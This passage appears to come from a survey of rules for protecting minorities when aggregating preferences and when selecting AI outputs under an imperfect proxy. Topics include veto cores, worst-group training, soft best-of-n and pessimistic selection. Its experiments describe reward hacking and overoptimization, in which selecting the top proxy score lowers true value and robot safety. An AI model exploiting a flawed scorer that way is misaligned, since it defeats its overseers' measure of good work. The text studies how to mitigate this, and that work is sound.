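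Counting satisfied people has some of the same faults as the probability rule, which also counts successes. It ranks A and C equally, although A leaves minority members 5 points short and C leaves them 1 point short. At a threshold of 7.5 it no longer favors B, because B then satisfies nobody. It would also leave 49 people unsatisfied to satisfy 51 others. The chooser could insist on an option that satisfies everyone, but often none exists. Adding up the shortfalls is a reasonable compromise, and at a threshold of 5 it picks B.

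### Before and after the coin lands

When the outcome is uncertain, a personal threshold can apply either to each person's chance of reaching it or to the chance that everyone reaches it. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a coin toss gives one of two people 10 and the other 0. Each person has an even chance of reaching 5, but the chance that both do is zero because one of them always gets 0.

Another option gives both people 4 for certain. The coin is better if we compare the lower of the two people's expected utilities, which is 5 with the coin and 4 with the certain option. The certain option is better if we compare what the worse-off person ends up with, which is 4 rather than the coin's 0. Economists call the first comparison ex ante and the second ex post.

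The two views can also disagree in less extreme cases. Ben Amor, Essghaier and Fargier (2015), in *Egalitarian Collective Decision Making under Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty*, give an example with two people and two possible outcomes. The first outcome gives one person 0.3 and the other 0.5, and the second gives them 1 and 0.4. Lottery 1 produces the first outcome with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. For lottery 2, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

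| | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First person's expected utility | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Second person's expected utility | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Lower of the two expectations | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Expected utility of whoever ends up worse off | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Roger Myerson named this disagreement the timing effect in 1981. He proved that, with ordinary probabilities, a chooser avoids it only by adding up utilities, with or without weights. Any rule that also favors equality therefore produces the effect. Adding avoids it because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so it makes no difference whether the chooser adds up utilities or takes expectations first.

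Ben Amor and colleagues found another solution for choosers who can only grade outcomes as more or less possible. Their cautious rule takes a minimum over outcomes and a minimum over people, which also gives the same result in either order, but it is extremely cautious about both outcomes and people.

Most choosers will therefore have to decide which view matters, and this depends partly on whether the decision recurs. If the coin is tossed every year for ten years, there is an 89% chance that both people average at least 3, but only a 25% chance that both average at least 5, because each must then win exactly five times. Taking turns would guarantee both an average of 5. For a single decision that people have to live with, the ex post view seems right, since a fair chance in the past is little help to someone who is now at 0. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm is an ex ante guarantee,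 so it does not protect people from that outcome.

### Whether people are like chances

A gamble may give someone a short, hard life if a coin lands heads and a long, happy one if it lands tails. A social policy may give Alice the short, hard life and Bob the long, happy one. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) starts from this similarity and asks whether caution about the gamble also justifies caution about the policy.

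Buchak's rule for gambles gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. For a policy, the share of people who get the improvement replaces the probability. With only two groups, the value of an option is

u(worse-off group) + I(s) · [ u(better-off group) − u(worse-off group) ],

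where s is the better-off group's share and I is the importance function. If I(s) = s, the value is average welfare. If I(s) is zero whenever s is below 1, only the worst-off count, and the rule is maximin. A function such as I(s) = s² lies between the two.

In the running example with I(s) = sᵏ, A is worth 10pᵏ, B is worth 7 and C is worth 4 + 4pᵏ. C never wins, and the choice between A and B depends on the size of the minority.

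| Importance function | Smallest minority for which the rule prefers B to A |
|---|---|
| s (average welfare) | 30% |
| s² | 16% |
| s⁵ | 7% |
| s¹⁰ | 3.5% |
| Maximin | Any minority at all |

A chooser has to justify the exponent, and could use the one that describes their own attitude to gambling. The standard objection, from John Rawls, is that this ignores the separateness of persons. Someone who gambles with their own prospects can accept a bad result because they might have had the good one, but a minority member who gets 0 under A was never going to get the majority's 10.

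Buchak replies that we already use a different standard when we take risks for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, which might be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle far worse, while ice is safe but less helpful. People may choose heat for themselves, but we ought to choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know. Buchak's principle is to use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know the person would accept more. Buchak then uses the same attitude to set the importance function for social policy.

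On this account, giving extra weight to the worst-off people has the same structure as giving extra weight to the worst possible outcomes, but a different justification. People may take more risk than the default for themselves, but they may not impose that risk on others. This would explain an experiment by Eric Nord in which people judging health outcomes gave the worst-off roughly five times the weight of the best-off, although most were much less cautious about risks to themselves.

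The argument assumes that we can compare different people's utilities, and Buchak concedes that nobody can say exactly where reasonable caution ends. Still, unlike caution about p, this kind of caution doesn't decrease as data accumulate. A chooser who used s¹⁰ would take B even if a census established that p is 0.9.

### Collective consent

Personal thresholds can differ from person to person. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), each person ranks the options and says which ones they find acceptable. The aim is a list of options that the group can consent to, from which somebody later chooses. The list can contain all, some or none of the options. The paper considers three grounds for leaving an option off: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

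An approval threshold rules out options with weak support by requiring at least a fixed share of people, such as half, to approve an option. This is easy to explain, but the approval count can be the same whether the objections are mild and scattered or come from a united minority that ranks the option last.

The disapproval veto core, which adapts an idea of the economist Hervé Moulin, gives groups a power to block options in proportion to their size. A group with share m of the population blocks an option if

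- no member of the group approves the option, and
- every member prefers more than a share 1 − m of all the options to it.

A group of 30% can therefore block an option if its members all prefer the same 70% or so of the alternatives to it. Moulin showed that no rule can guarantee groups more blocking power than this without sometimes blocking every option.

The veto core can let through options that hardly anyone likes, because people who reject an option for different reasons may not agree on what is better. The approval-weighted veto core fixes this by measuring a group against the number of people who approve the option. The group blocks it if

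(group members) / (people who approve the option) > 1 − (share of options that all members prefer to it),

again provided that no member approves the option. If the people who reject an option outnumber those who approve it, the left side exceeds 1 and the option is blocked. Everything on the list therefore has the approval of at least half the population. The guaranteed blocking power of a group with share m rises from m to m/(1 − m), which is only slightly more for a small group.

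Measuring groups against approvers also prevents new opponents of an option from helping it pass. Suppose 65 people approve A and 35 reject it, and the 35 all prefer both other options. Under the disapproval veto core they block A, because 35% is more than a third. If six more people join who also reject A but dislike the other options even more, the 35 become 33.0% of the total and A passes. The approval-weighted core still compares the 35 with the 65 approvers, so A stays blocked.

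The disapproval Smith set compares options in pairs and removes those that have clearly better alternatives. A person counts in favor of x over y if they approve x but not y, or if they reject both and prefer x. People who approve both don't count. An option stays if a chain of wins or ties leads from it to every other option. If everyone approves some option, only options with unanimous approval remain.

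In the running example, let everyone's threshold be 5. The majority then approves all three options, and the minority approves only B.

| Rule | When it removes A | When it removes C |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by at least half | Minority above 1/2 | Minority above 1/2 |
| Disapproval veto core | Minority above 1/3 | Minority above 2/3 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | Minority above 1/4 | Minority above 2/5 |
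| Disapproval Smith set | Always | Always |

At the point estimate of p = 0.8, the minority makes up 20%, which is too small a share for either veto core to protect it from A when there are only three options. If A were the minority's last choice among n options, the minority could block it with a share above 1/n under the disapproval veto core and above 1/(n + 1) under the approval-weighted version. With six options, 20% would be enough under either.

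The Smith set protects a minority of any size, but on its own it does not ensure that options have majority support. Applying it to the options that survive the approval-weighted core satisfies all three requirements, but there may be no such options. If half the group accepts only x and the other half accepts only y, the approval-weighted core blocks both, and the group has to keep the status quo or look for something new.

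### How often majorities override a minority

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five sets of preferences. In CoVal, annotators ranked four AI responses to each of 319 ethical questions and could mark responses as unacceptable. The kidney data came from 301 people's priorities for allocating transplants, which the researchers used to score randomly generated recipients. Each synthetic case had 50 voters and five options. The table shows the number of cases in which a rule accepted at least one option that the disapproval veto core would block.

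| Rule | CoVal (319 cases) | Kidney (60 cases) | Synthetic (600 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by at least half | 50 | 37 | 115 |
| Average utility above the average personal threshold | 12 | 27 | 3 |
| Smallest total shortfall below personal thresholds | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Disapproval Smith set | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the definitions, because the approval-weighted core blocks everything that the disapproval veto core blocks. In almost a sixth of the CoVal cases, a majority approved something that a united minority had grounds to veto. A threshold on the average did better on the CoVal cases but failed in nearly half of the kidney cases. No rule failed in the remaining data, which come from nine surveys about real elections and 60 cases based on dilemmas for self-driving cars.

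Protecting minorities was also a poor guide on its own. The disapproval veto core accepted options that fewer than half of people approved of in 52 CoVal cases and in every election, kidney and self-driving case. In the typical election, the least popular option it accepted had 4% approval.

### Maximizing for the worst-off group

A chooser can protect a minority while still maximizing, by maximizing a quantity that reflects how each group is doing. Two methods train a chatbot for whichever group is doing worst. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the lowest reward of any group, and Group Robust Preference Optimization minimizes the highest training loss of any group.

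These goals can lead to different results. In the running example, the lowest group utility is 0 for A, 7 for B and 4 for C, so maximizing it selects B. Suppose instead that the chooser has only comparisons, and the minority's ranking is the exact reverse of the majority's. Any score gap that fits one group better fits the other worse, so the higher of the two groups' losses is smallest when all three options have equal scores. Minimizing that loss no longer favors the majority, but it doesn't identify B as acceptable to both groups.

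Maximizing the lowest reward requires comparing scores between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to all of the minority's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the lowest scores become 10 for A, 7 for B and 8 for C, so the rule now selects A. As with thresholds on such scores, the chooser has to measure from a reference option, such as the current policy.

### Different answers for different groups

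Sometimes the groups don't have to share an option. If the majority could have A and the minority B, average welfare at p = 0.8 would be 9.4 and nobody would get less than 7. A chatbot can do this by adapting to what it knows about a user, but a town has to choose one route for its bypass.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for this called GLHF. Developers name the groups in advance, and the groups may overlap. Training a separate model for every combination of ten groups could require over a thousand models, so GLHF instead trains one policy that depends on a user's group memberships. It keeps a candidate policy for each group, combines the candidates for the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after one comparison from that user.

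Within every named group, no single alternative would then beat the policy by more than a small margin on average, so each group gets the best distortion guarantee that any rule can offer a whole population. The guarantee improves when a group's members want similar things, and becomes nearly perfect if they share a favorite option.

In one experiment, Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare with held-out ratings. The worst-treated group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF, which serves everyone from the same distribution. This means that the group's best fixed choice would have raised its welfare by 8% over GLHF and 28% over NLHF. GLHF is a clear improvement here, although four coffees are a much narrower range of options than the answers a chatbot can give.

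This approach suits the Pell Grant example if the chatbot knows a student's family income. But the guarantee applies to each group's average, so it can fail to protect a smaller minority within a named group. It also compares how well each group does with how well that group could have done, and doesn't require groups to be equally well off.

### Fairness without a common scale

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing utilities between people. In the paper, a policy is q-quantile fair if every person likes it at least as much as a share q of all possible policies. (This q is unrelated to the fraction in a quantilizer.) Multiplying someone's rewards by ten, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change how they rank the policies, so it doesn't affect which policies are q-quantile fair.

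However much people disagree, some policy achieves a q of at least 1/e, or about 37%. We can describe each policy by how often it leads to each situation and takes each action there. These descriptions form a convex shape, and each person's expected reward is a linear function on it. The policy at the shape's center of mass achieves the bound. For any one person, the policies that are no better than this one lie on one side of a flat cut through the center, and Branko Grünbaum proved that each side of such a cut contains at least 1/e of the volume.

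The guarantee can't be improved in general. If three people each want a different action all the time, someone will get their action at most a third of the time, and the highest possible q is 4/9. With more people in the same position, the limit falls toward 1/e. In easier cases a much higher q may be possible, so the method searches for the policy with the highest q.

Alamdari and colleagues tested this rule on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the rule produced a Gini index of 0.02, where 0 means everyone does equally well. The index was 0.29 for a rule that maximized the lowest reward and 0.44 for one that maximized the total. The simulation gave people rewards on very different scales and then judged the results on a common scale, which favors rules that ignore scale. That is fair if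 the scales are arbitrary, but if they reflect how much people have at stake, the rule discards important information.

In the running example, if the chooser may use any lottery over A, B and C, the lottery with the highest q picks A with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.55. Everyone likes it at least as much as 54% of the possible lotteries. But a minority member's expected utility is only 3.9, and the whole minority gets 0 almost half the time. The result is the same whether the minority makes up 1% of the group or 40%.

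### Making large losses hard to offset

Inequality-averse aggregation compares people and gives a further gain less weight the better off someone already is. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) applies this to people's power to pursue their own goals. In the simplest case, a person who can freely choose among k outcomes adds −1/k to the total, so someone with two outcomes to choose from adds −1/2 and someone with only one adds −1.

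Taking away a person's last real choice therefore lowers the total by 1/2. Giving more choices to one other person who already has at least two can't make up for this, because that person's contribution is already at least −1/2 and always stays below 0. This is a useful safeguard, but it fails when enough other people gain. If two other people go from two choices to eight, they gain 3/8 each, or 3/4 together, so the total rises.

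We can apply the same curve to welfare in the running example by counting −2⁻ᵘ for a person with utility u. The rule then picks B if the minority is larger than 6.7%, C if it is between 0.3% and 6.7%, and A if it is smaller than 0.3%. Unlike average welfare or Buchak's rule, it sometimes picks the compromise. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot with their objective, but the robot helped only one person, so the experiment didn't test trade-offs between people.

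### When a few people can block a large gain

The obvious objection to protecting minorities is that everyone else may lose too much. Suppose one option gives 10 to everyone except one person in a million, who gets 4.9, and another gives everyone 5. Maximin selects the second option, and so does the disapproval Smith set if the threshold is 5, even though almost everyone loses 5 points and one person gains only 0.1.

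This is a good argument against rules that look only at the worst-off person, but it is much weaker against proportional vetoes. Under the disapproval veto core, a group of 1% can block only options from the bottom 1% of its members' shared ranking. Buchak's rule also gives the better-off a claim. It might be reasonable to ask them to give up 20 units so that the worse-off can have 10, but perhaps not to give up 2,000 for the same benefit.

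Proportional vetoes can still lead to high distortion. Rossi (2026) discusses this in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, using a model where voters and options are points in space and voters are worse off the farther they are from the winner. Distortion here compares options by their total distance from voters instead of by average welfare. Moulin's original proportional veto core has a distortion of 2m − 1 with m options, which is 5 for three options and 19 for ten.

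A different version, the plurality veto core, has a distortion of 3, the lowest that any rule without randomness can achieve. It measures the options a group prefers by their share of first-place votes instead of by their number. In the running example, only the minority's own votes count toward the options it prefers to A. Blocking A would therefore take more than half of the group, so no minority can do it. Intermediate versions count the options in each voter's top k places and have a distortion of 2k + 1 for k below m. A larger k gives minorities more protection but lowers worst-case efficiency.

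These are worst cases, and an ordinary decision may involve no such sacrifice. The opposite failure of proportional vetoes may be more worrying, since they leave a 20% minority with 0 in the running example. A fixed minimum for serious harms, with proportional vetoes for ordinary disagreements, would deal with both problems fairly well. Rawls's theory similarly puts basic liberties for everyone before rules about distribution.

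### When people overstate what they need

If a personal threshold gives someone a veto, they have a reason to exaggerate it. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly and leave the question of incentives to future work. In the running example, the majority has the most to gain from lying. The table shows what remains in the disapproval Smith set if the minority reports its true threshold of 5.

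| Threshold that majority members report | Options they approve | What the Smith set keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | A, B and C | B |
| Above 7, up to 8 | A and C | C |
| Above 8, up to 10 | A | A |

If the majority claims that nothing below 9 is acceptable, it gets its favorite option and the minority gets 0. The approval-weighted veto core is harder to exploit in this way. A minority larger than 1/4 can still block A, because the majority's claim doesn't change how many people approve A or how the minority ranks the options. But the majority can now block B, and everyone rejects C, so no option is left.

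Ordinary preference training is open to manipulation too. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport because the fitted scores follow Borda count. Suppose p is 0.6. With honest answers, A has the highest Borda count. If minority members pretend to prefer C to B, C wins every comparison with B and 40% of those with A, an average of 70%, while A wins 60% against both. C is then selected, and the minority gets 4 instead of 0. This works for any minority above 1/3. Misreporting makes the outcome fairer here, but a developer can't count on that, and a majority that expected it could defeat it by pretending to prefer B to C.

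One remedy is to set a common threshold that nobody can adjust, such as an official minimum income. This removes the incentive to exaggerate but ignores real differences in need, for example between people with and without a disability. Quantile fairness removes the benefit of exaggerating how strongly one feels, but people can still lie about how they rank the options. When the stakes are high, checking facts about people's circumstances is probably better than asking them how much would be enough.

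### Groups that nobody has labeled

Worst-group training and GLHF protect only the groups that someone has thought to define. Veto cores work without group labels, because any set of people who share an objection can block an option. For example, low-income students wouldn't have to tell anyone their income to block answers that leave out the Pell Grant.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a statement in the proportional veto core when there are far too many possible statements to list. The method takes a sample of n people and a sample of statements from a language model. The people take turns removing the statements they like least, and each person removes about 1/n of the sample. Any statement that survives is in the proportional veto core, up to a small error ε.

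Suppose a group is entitled to block some statement. While that statement remains, the members won't remove anything they all prefer to it, so they have to use their vetoes on the rest, which includes the statement itself. By the definition of blocking, they have more than enough vetoes to remove all of these, so the statement must be removed before their vetoes run out.

The group's power depends on which statements the model tends to write. If the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority the other 1%, any group of more than 1% that prefers the neutral summaries can block the insult. If it wrote the insult half the time, a small group could not block it. Chooi and colleagues therefore stress that the source of the statements must be acceptable to the voters. Whoever picks that source, or adds many near-copies of one option to a short list, can shift power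 from one group to another.

Although veto cores don't need labels, they require several answers from each person to show that the same people object to an option and agree on what is better. The anonymous single comparisons used in most RLHF can't show this.

### Small groups and noisy estimates

A group is harder to protect when there is less data about it. GLHF's error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of members who have answered, so a group that makes up 4% of users has about five times the error of the whole population. The method of Chooi and colleagues gives no blocking power to groups smaller than a fraction ε of the population, and the number of samples it needs is proportional to 1/ε². Protecting groups of 1% instead of 5% therefore takes about 25 times as many samples. Chooi and colleagues prove that no other method can do substantially better in the worst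 case.

Rules that help the worst-off group are also subject to the optimizer's curse, in reverse. If ten groups are equally well off and the estimates of their welfare are equally noisy, the lowest estimate will be too low by 1.54 standard errors on average. The smallest groups usually have the noisiest estimates, so a chooser may keep redirecting effort toward whichever small group happened to give a few bad ratings.

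Shrinking the estimates toward the overall mean reduces this error but can hide real harm. Suppose group averages have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and individual ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 4. If four members of a small group give an average rating of 3.5, the corrected estimate is 5.25, which is above the threshold of 5. If 36 members gave the same average, the corrected estimate would be 3.85, which is below it. With only four ratings, the chooser should collect more data before concluding that the group is fine.

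The most direct solution is to survey more members of small groups than a proportional sample would include, and to weight the answers when calculating the overall average. In a proportional survey of 1,000 people, a group making up 2% of the population would supply only 20 answers. Raising that to 200 would cut the group's standard error by about two-thirds while leaving 800 answers for everyone else. This requires knowing who belongs to the group, so it can't help a minority that nobody has identified.

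## Experiments: cautious selection against taking the top score

Most of the comparisons so far rest on proofs or small calculations. To test the rules experimentally, researchers need a proxy for the chooser to use and a better measure of true value that the chooser can't see. They usually generate many candidates, use each rule to select one based on the proxy, and grade the selected candidates with the better measure. Adding candidates increases the optimization pressure on the proxy.

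Very few of the alternatives to taking the top score in these experiments apply a threshold, as satisficing does. Some only add randomness, and others mark down doubtful options.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates from a base distribution and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λs), where s is the candidate's proxy score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

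Khalaf and colleagues tested cautious selection on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. They treated the score from AlpacaRM, a reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences, as the true value. They then trained much smaller proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by AlpacaRM. In some runs they added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among annotators. Random noise is a poor imitation of a divided group, because the members of such a group would disagree in the same direction every time.

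In runs with overoptimization, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-n reached the peak reward and stayed there as n increased. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the proxy.

A more controlled test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy was accurate except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when only the top 5% of responses were affected, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% higher true reward than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

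A short calculation shows where the peak lies. Let u be a candidate's percentile on the proxy and v(u) the average true value at that percentile. If the chooser uses percentiles as scores and has a large pool of candidates, the selected percentile has a density proportional to exp(λu). Differentiating the average true value gives

d/dλ E[v(u)] = E[ v(u) · (u − E[u]) ] = Cov( v(u), u ).

Raising λ therefore helps as long as higher scores go with higher true values among the options the rule currently selects. At the peak, the covariance between score and true value is zero. To find the peak, the chooser needs true values for a sample of options. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a stronger, more expensive judge.

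This makes the comparison with best-of-n less impressive, because a chooser who has such a sample could also use it to pick n. Suppose each option's true value equals its percentile, except that options in the top tenth are worthless. A random option is then worth 0.41 on average.

| Rule | Best setting | Average true value | Much stronger setting | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 3 | 0.49 | n = 50 | Below 0.01 |
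| Soft selection from a very large pool | λ = 2.5 | 0.46 | λ = 50 | Below 0.01 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.44 | 0.56 | q = 0.1 | 0 |

All three rules do reasonably well at the right setting and fail at a much stronger one. Khalaf and colleagues likewise found that best-of-n avoided the decline if they stopped at the right n. The advantage of soft selection is that the chooser doesn't have to stop at a particular number of candidates.

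They also propose drawing the number of candidates at random, as one plus a Poisson variable. For the same average proxy score, this keeps the KL divergence from the base distribution within about 0.007 of the lowest possible value, with only one parameter to tune.

Soft selection adds randomness without adjusting for who loses. If A, B and C from the running example are the only candidates and λ is 1, it picks A with probability 0.55, B with 0.20 and C with 0.25. A minority member's expected utility is then 2.4, compared with 3.7 if the chooser picked each of the three with equal probability.

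### Soft selection for robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. The simulated tasks included placing an apple on a plate without touching nearby obstacles or a human hand. At each decision, π0.5 generated up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a checking program predicted their results and scored them for safety and progress.

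The checker was a physics simulator with deliberate errors. In one version the predicted arm responded too weakly to commands, in another it responded too strongly, and in a third the predicted object positions were off by about 10 centimeters. Khattar and colleagues then ran the selected movements in the accurate simulator. They recorded how often the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule, and how often it broke one.

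Across 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free checker, 75 candidates gave 49.8% safe completion and 4.5% violations. Taking the top score therefore helped on average despite the errors, but it made results much worse in some cases. When the predicted arm responded too strongly, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered safe completion on the hardest tasks involving human hands from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%.

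Soft selection improved the results at 75 candidates. The table shows the settings that Khattar and colleagues highlight, where β plays the role of λ.

| Error in the checker | Top score: safe completion | Top score: violations | Soft selection: safe completion | Soft selection: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly (β = 16) | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly (β = 8) | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |
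| Noisy object positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |

Khattar and colleagues call this a modest mitigation, which seems right. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a four-point difference in safe completion is only about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent. They also compared the values of β on the same episodes, which overstates how well the best one performs. No single β was best for both measures under every kind of error, and at β = 0.5 most of the benefit of the checker disappeared.

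Changing the weights on safety and progress raised safe completion to 86% on the hardest human-hand tasks. But the new weights made both measures worse across the held-out tasks when the predicted arm responded too weakly.

### Pessimism about unusual options

The KL penalty described earlier lets probabilities grow exponentially with the score. Huang and colleagues use a penalty that grows faster when an option becomes much more likely than it was under the base distribution D. Their chooser picks a policy π to maximize

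E_π[s] − (β/2) · E_D[ (π/D − 1)² ].

This keeps the average of (π/D)² small, which limits the harm from errors in the score by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound given earlier. The solution is

π(a) = D(a) · max( 0, (s(a) − c)/β ),

with c set so that the probabilities add up to 1. An option's probability now rises in a straight line with its score, and options scoring below c get none.

In the running example, the base distribution was 10% A, 50% B and 40% C. With β = 1, this rule picks A with probability 0.18. If an error raised A's score from 8 to 10, that probability would rise to 0.36, compared with 0.67 under the KL penalty. With the same error, the minority's expected shortfall below 5 would be 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 under the KL penalty.

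To apply the rule without listing every possible response, the chooser draws N responses from the base distribution and finds the c for which the weights (s − c)/β average 1, counting negative weights as zero. It then goes through the responses in order, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

Suppose the reward model has root-mean-square error ε under the base distribution, and the chooser wants to match a better policy whose average likelihood ratio is C. With enough samples, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

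√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C. This matches the lower limit from the section on quantilizers up to a constant, so no method can have a much better guarantee. For best-of-n, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), even with the ideal n. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of eight therefore reduces the bound by the same factor for the pessimistic rule, but only by a factor of four for best-of-n.

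The guarantee also still holds as N grows, because β limits how strongly the chooser optimizes the score, and N only determines how accurately the chooser follows the rule. Choosing the ideal β requires knowing ε and C, which is unrealistic, but a poor choice doesn't make extra samples dangerous.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, harder competition problems, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. They defined true value as whether the answer was correct. When a weak reward model scored 8,192 candidates from the language model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to a single random response, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%.

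Pessimism did better than best-of-n in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but the error ranges were clearly separate only for school mathematics with the weak model. Each comparison used the best β for pessimism but a fixed n for best-of-n, which favored pessimism. The researchers suspect the differences were small because best-of-n is already close to optimal in theory when answers are simply right or wrong.

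### Penalizing individual scores

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative, although Block co-wrote both papers. The method penalizes departures from the base distribution whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about a particular response. Their alternative subtracts a penalty from each response's score and always selects the response with the highest result.

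The penalty is calculated from the errors of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. A large error indicates that a response is unlike those the network was trained on. Making the network larger improved its predictions but led to worse answers being selected, probably because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

The researchers generated up to 512 responses per question with Llama-3.2-3B and checked the selected answers for correctness. They trained the penalty on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and also applied it to two harder sets.

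| Questions | Number of responses | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best number | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Best number | 11.5% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| MATH-500 | 512 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Best number | 17.3% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 512 | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty reduced the decline at 512 responses in all three sets. On the two harder sets, the penalty worked best when the chooser ignored the reward model altogether and took the most familiar-looking response. Carey's quantilizer experiments also suggested that imitation improved safety more than selection did.

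Familiarity also helps with the required answer format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding badly formatted answers, and that part wouldn't carry over to judgments about what a group wants.

The Bayesian correction described earlier penalizes a divisive option only while few people have answered. A penalty for unfamiliarity needn't shrink as more people answer, but it favors whatever past choosers picked most often, which is a problem if that was A.

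### Choosing by the low end of a distribution of scores

The preference model from Siththaranjan and colleagues is closer to the problem of a divided group, because its spread of utilities represents disagreement in the labels. One version describes each response's utility with a normal distribution, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility levels. The chooser can rank responses by average utility or, more cautiously, by utility at the 0.01 quantile.

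They trained it on the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels described earlier, without showing it which criterion applied. In the original dataset, the criterion was too easy to guess from the prompt, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons with the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, so the labels were also quite noisy.

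They tested the models on 187 pairs of chatbot responses to jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. They also measured, on ordinary prompts, how often each model gave the higher score to the response that human annotators had judged more helpful.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, ran the same test with two methods that keep many scoring functions instead of one distribution per response. A Bayesian method samples functions that could plausibly have produced the data. Their own method, POPL, goes through the comparisons in random order and discards the functions that get each one wrong, unless that would discard all that remain. Different orders leave different functions, so the final set can represent conflicting preferences. With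 both methods, the cautious chooser uses the 10th percentile of a response's scores across the functions.

| Preference model | Harmful response scored higher, using the average | Harmful response scored higher, using the low quantile | Helpfulness accuracy, using the average | Helpfulness accuracy, using the low quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one score | 25.1% | | 68.2% | |
| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 20.3% | 68.4% | 66.4% |
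| Ten levels | 32.1% | 13.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Bayesian sample | 28.3% | 27.8% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 15.0% | 66.1% | 65.7% |

Using the low quantile reduced the ten-level model's harmful choices from 60 pairs to 25 with no loss of helpfulness accuracy. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in 47 pairs, so the improvement over that model is smaller, and accuracy is two points lower. The reduction is still large, and it required no information about which criterion lay behind any label.

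Caution can also fail, as it did with the Bayesian sample. Using its low quantile hardly reduced the harmful choices, and helpfulness accuracy dropped almost to chance. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute this to the underlying Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't handle conflicting preferences well. The Bayesian sample represents uncertainty about a single scoring function, so being cautious about that uncertainty did little to address the disagreement between two criteria.

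These tests involve little optimization, because each model only ranked two existing responses. Neither paper's test shows what would happen if a chatbot searched thousands of responses for one with a high 0.01 quantile. That quantile is also an estimate and can be wrong.

A 0.01 quantile taken across people would favor the minority in the running example. If the minority makes up more than 1% of the group, the quantile is 0 for A, 7 for B and 4 for C, so the chooser would take B. But the same rule can reject an option that helps a minority. Suppose an ordinary admissions answer is worth 5 to every student, and adding Pell Grant information makes it worth 10 to the poorest 20% and 4.8 to everyone else. The average rises to 5.84, but the 0.01 quantile falls from 5 to 4.8, so the cautious chooser leaves the information out.

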